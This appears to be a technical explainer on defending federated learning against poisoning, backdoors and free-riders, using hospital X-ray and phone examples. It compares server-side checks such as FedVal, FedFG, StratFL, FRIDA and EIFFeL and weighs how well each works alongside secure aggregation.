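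With some kinds of masking, the client can lie about what it submitted. If a client hides the number 9 by adding a mask of 20, the server receives 29. When challenged, the client can claim that the number was 5 and the mask 24. To prevent this, the server can open the same piece of every client's update and compare the sum of the opened values with the sum from secure aggregation. But Karakoç and colleagues point out that two colluding clients can still pass this check with false values. If the second client submitted 1 and also claims 5, the submitted and claimed values both add up to 10, and neither claimed value looks too large.

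The experiment used ten clients training on handwritten digits, and one client added random noise to its update. The server opened one layer with 3,200 weights and, for each client, added up the differences between its weights and everyone else's. The noisy client stood out clearly. This was an easy case, because the honest clients drew their images at random from the same collection and the attacker did not try to hide.

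Karakoç and colleagues also tested what the server could learn from the opened pieces. With a complete gradient, a known attack reconstructed the training image after refining its guess about 100 times. When the researchers removed some of the gradient's numbers, the attack hadn't produced a recognisable image after 200 refinements. The test covered only one gradient, however. Over hundreds of training rounds, the server would see each layer's gradient many times, always computed from the same hospital's X-rays, and might be able to combine what it learned.

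The method adds little data but requires an extra exchange of messages in every round. The hospitals should also compare the requests they receive, because a curious server could otherwise request different pieces from each of them, or more than they agreed to reveal.

### Running known inputs through the submitted model

A server with access to a client's full update can test it without querying the client. Adding u_i to w_t gives a complete model, which the server can run on X-rays with known diagnoses. The client takes no part in this step, so it can't recognise the test, share the answers or respond from a clean copy. To pass, its update must produce a model that behaves well on the server's inputs.

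A single average score can be unfair to unusual clients, though. *FedVal* (Valadi, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) therefore scores each client's model separately on every category and uses the scores as weights. A model scores higher if its loss on a category is below the average of all clients' models, and categories on which the models do badly count for more. If a category's average loss is twice the overall average, the initial settings multiply its importance by 2³, or eight.

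Under this system, a hospital that is the only one with examples of a rare disease could receive a high weight even though its update looks nothing like the others. In the paper's experiments, accuracy on under-represented categories rose from 32% to 53%. Valadi and colleagues also report protection against poisoning when 80% of the participating clients were malicious, and say that ten test images per category can be enough. But the server needs relevant images. If it has no X-rays of children, for example, it can't measure what the children's hospital has contributed.

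### Synthetic probes in FedFG

Some servers have no labelled data. *FedFG* (Wang, Pan and Yao, 2026) has the clients supply the material for the test instead. Each client splits its network into an extractor, which turns an image into a list of features and never leaves the client, and a classifier, which turns features into a diagnosis. The client also trains a generator, a small network that imitates the extractor's output for any given label. It sends the generator and the classifier to the server.

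The server then does the following:

1. It averages the generators and uses the result to produce artificial features, each with a known label.
2. It runs these through every client's classifier and records how often each one gives the right label.
3. It measures how much each classifier's predictions differ from those of the others.
4. It drops any client whose predictions differ too much, or whose accuracy is less than half the clients' average.
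5. It averages what remains, giving more weight to the more accurate clients.

For the third step, Wang and colleagues use the Hellinger distance, which is 0 for identical predictions and 1 for predictions that have nothing in common. For two sets of probabilities *p* and *q*, it is

d(p, q) = (1/√2) × √( Σ (√p_k − √q_k)² )

Suppose one hospital's classifier gives an artificial pneumonia case a 90% probability of pneumonia, a second hospital's gives it 80%, and a poisoned one gives it 10%. The two honest classifiers are 0.10 apart, while the first and the poisoned one are 0.63 apart. The server averages these distances over many probes and sets the limit at the median client's distance plus about 4.4 times the typical deviation from that median.

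The main tests had ten clients, one to three of them malicious, and 100 rounds of training. The attackers reversed their updates, manipulated the direction of the average, or pulled the model towards a bad one. On handwritten digits, FedFG's accuracy stayed between 94.6% and 95.6% with evenly distributed data and between 89.7% and 92.4% with unevenly distributed data. Other defences sometimes did slightly better with uneven data, but the two strongest of these each fell to about 10% or less against at least one attack. In a further test on pictures of clothing, Wang and colleagues raised the malicious share to half of the clients, and FedFG lost little or no accuracy.

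Most of these attacks began in round 20, when the model and generators were already fairly good. When attacks began at the start of training, FedFG failed in one of the cases tested, where clients had unequal data and 30% of them reversed their updates. This hints at a design weakness. The probes come from an average that includes the attackers' generators, so enough bad generators could spoil the test. The comparison of predictions also depends on what the other clients submit, so a colluding majority could make the honest hospitals look like outliers.

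The method requires each client to train a generator as well as its own network. Wang and colleagues say this extra work may be a problem in very large federations. They leave the study of attackers that adapt to the defence for later.

### Beliefs that change from round to round

An attacker that poisons only some of its updates may look acceptable in any single round. Twarakavi and Nadendla (2026), in *StratFL*, model an attacker that chooses a number *a* between 0 and 1 and submits

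(1 − 2a) × g

in place of its honest gradient *g*. At *a* = 0 the client is honest, and at *a* = 1 it reverses its gradient completely. At *a* = 0.5 it sends nothing useful, like a free-rider. The attacker adjusts *a* as it goes, weighing the damage it does against the risk that the server will stop using its updates.

The server holds 1,000 labelled images of its own. In each round it measures the loss of every client's model on these images and compares it with the loss expected from honest training, which is at least 1% below the previous model's. It converts the difference into a number between 0 and 1 and averages this over the last five rounds to estimate how likely the client is to be compromised. It then adjusts each client's weight to reduce the combined model's expected loss.

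The printed formula has the wrong sign, so that a client which improves the model would look more suspicious. The explanation in the text makes the intention clear. With the sign corrected, and ℓ for the loss, a single round contributes

1 / (1 + e^(−x)), where x = ℓ_client − 0.99 × ℓ_previous

Suppose the previous model's loss was 0.50. An honest client that lowers it to 0.40 gets a belief of 0.48, and an attacker that raises it to 0.70 gets 0.55. An attacker that behaves honestly in four of every five rounds averages 0.49, barely above the honest client's 0.48. So the belief alone is a weak signal when the differences in loss are this small, and much depends on how the server adjusts the weights.

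Twarakavi and Nadendla tested StratFL with ten clients over 50 rounds. On handwritten digits, its accuracy stayed above 99% with up to 70% of clients malicious, while the accuracy of the coordinate-by-coordinate median fell to 10% when half were malicious. StratFL's accuracy also collapsed when nine of the ten clients were malicious. On photographs, accuracy fell as the number of attackers grew, but less than with other methods. The server's weights settled within five rounds on digits and ten on photographs.

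The server tests each client on the server's own images, so it doesn't need most clients to be honest. It does need 1,000 labelled examples, half as many as each of the hospitals has. The simulated attackers all chose the same *a*, and the paper doesn't show how that choice changed over time. The results are therefore better evidence that the check works against persistent attackers than against one that attacks only occasionally.

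### Why a backdoor can pass

The server won't find the backdoor by running ordinary X-rays through the dishonest hospital's model, however many it uses, because none of them has the small white square in the corner.

If the server knew the trigger, it could paste the same square onto a hundred pneumonia cases and see that the model now called them healthy. But a square of 20 by 20 pixels fits into an X-ray of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels in about a million positions, and the trigger could have any other shape or brightness. It could also be something that already appears in some X-rays, such as a certain model of pacemaker. The server may not need an exact guess, because a backdoor can also respond to patterns that resemble its trigger. Trying some likely triggers takes little compute and is worth doing, but finding nothing is only weak evidence against triggers that the server didn't try.

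Even this is difficult in FedFG, because the server never receives the extractors and so cannot process an image with a square pasted on it. Wang and colleagues did not test backdoors, and Twarakavi and Nadendla leave them to future work.

### Looking for traces of training

To detect free-riders, the server can check only whether the update shows any sign that the client trained on real data. *FRIDA* (Recasens, Horváth and colleagues, 2024) does this in two ways, both using privacy attacks, which are methods for extracting information about someone's training data from a model.

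In one version, the server gives every client the same 100 labelled images, called canaries, and asks the clients to train on them after their own data. The server then checks each client's loss on the canaries. A model usually has a lower loss on images it has trained on, so a client with an unusual loss probably skipped them. The server can also compare the update with the gradients of the canaries and of images it did not send. If the client trained on the canaries, its update should be more similar to the canary gradients.

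The other version uses the last layer of an update to infer roughly what share of a client's data carries each label, and needs no canaries. These shares vary from round to round in much the same way for all genuine clients. The shares inferred from fake updates tend to vary more or less than those of genuine clients, or to resemble a mixture of the federation's average and pure chance.

Free-riders are easier to detect when clients train on the canaries more times. For one of Fraboni and colleagues' free-rider strategies, with similar data at every client, the detection score rose from 0.60 with one pass through the canaries to 0.99 with five. With 100 clients, the canary checks took the server between 2 and 2.6 seconds per round, and the check on label shares took 0.3 seconds.

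For most of its scores, FRIDA flags any client more than one standard deviation from the average. If honest clients' scores follow a bell curve, this rule would flag about 32% of clients even in a round with no free-riders. A federation that wanted to punish flagged clients would need a much wider limit.

A free-rider can also train only on the canaries. Three passes over 100 images take 15% of the work of one pass over 2,000. Recasens and colleagues assume in their main tests that free-riders lack the computing power even for this, which is plausible for some phones but not for a hospital. The method also isn't meant to catch poisoners, since a hospital that trains on false labels still leaves plenty of evidence that it trained.

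The better the detector works, the more it reveals about a client's data. To check that a hospital has real patients, the server estimates what proportion of them have pneumonia. Recasens and colleagues suggest using two servers, so that the one that inspects the updates doesn't know who sent them. Clients could instead add noise to their updates, which weakens privacy attacks in general but makes the shared model less accurate. The check on label shares still worked with the noise added.

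### What secure aggregation leaves visible

Most of these checks require the client's unmasked update, which secure aggregation hides from the server. If the server adds a masked update to w_t, the resulting model is meaningless, and running X-rays through it reveals nothing about the client.

A probe on the server's own data works even when the client hides its update, because the client calculates the gradient for the server's 16 images without using the update. For the same reason, a correct answer gives the server no information about the update. To check the update, the server needs information from the update itself, from a proof or from hardware that it trusts.

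| Check | Works with hidden updates? | What the server learns about one client's update |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient on the server's data | Yes | Nothing |
| Sentinel | Not as published, because the client sends the update openly | That the approved program produced it |
| EIFFeL | Yes | That it obeys a public rule |
| FASIL | Partly | The values in the opened pieces |
| FedFG | No, but the extractor stays private | How the classifier behaves on artificial features |
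| FedVal and StratFL | No | How the model behaves on the server's images |
| FRIDA | No, though a second server can hide the sender | Whether it contains traces of training |

Sentinel could probably be adapted so that the protected hardware also applies the masks and signs the masked update. The server could then verify the signature without seeing the unmasked update.

The server can always test the combined model, which may reveal that someone has done damage, but not who. A compromise is to aggregate in smaller groups. With four groups of five hospitals, a bad result from one group narrows the search to five suspects, and each hospital's update is still hidden among five. Recasens and colleagues note that such methods usually identify misbehaviour less accurately than those that examine each client.

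### Choosing a combination

For twenty hospitals that have signed a contract, the weakest point is the data, because neither attestation nor a proof of training would detect labels that were false from the start. The federation could send an outside radiologist to each hospital to review a random sample of its registered X-rays. If 200 of a hospital's 2,000 X-rays had false labels, a sample of 50 would miss all of them only about 0.5% of the time. The radiologist might also notice white squares on the images.

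Replay audits or attestation can then tie each update to those registered X-rays. Replay is the better choice if the hospitals don't trust one another's hardware, and attestation is better if they mainly worry about hackers getting into an honest hospital's computers.

If the hospitals will show the server their updates, the server should also run each updated model on labelled X-rays, including some with likely triggers added, and score every disease and age group separately. Otherwise, an EIFFeL-style limit on update length can replace the individual tests, and the server can test the combined model. The gradient probe adds little protection against poisoning here, but it is a low-overhead way to find hospitals with the wrong model version or faulty software.

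Phones need a different approach. Each one will probably take part only once, so the server can't accumulate evidence about it over five rounds or compare its label shares with the previous round's. Nobody can inspect what people type. Deposits and expulsion are weak deterrents, and users have good reason to insist on secure aggregation.

The federation can instead limit what any one phone can do, and the most useful check is a proof that each hidden update is within a maximum length. EIFFeL's secret sharing still works when many phones drop out. With 100 phones, ten of them dishonest, the remaining shares would be enough to recover a value even if more than 60 phones went offline. However, each phone has to send a share to every other phone, so in a round with thousands of phones, the federation would have to divide them into groups.

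A length limit does little if one attacker can pose as thousands of phones. Attestation helps even if it covers only the device and not the training, because each fake participant then needs a real phone with its own key. After each round, the server should test the combined model before sending it out, and go back to the previous version if accuracy has dropped. A backdoor could still pass that test, so the limit on each phone's influence should be strict enough that planting one takes many phones and many rounds.
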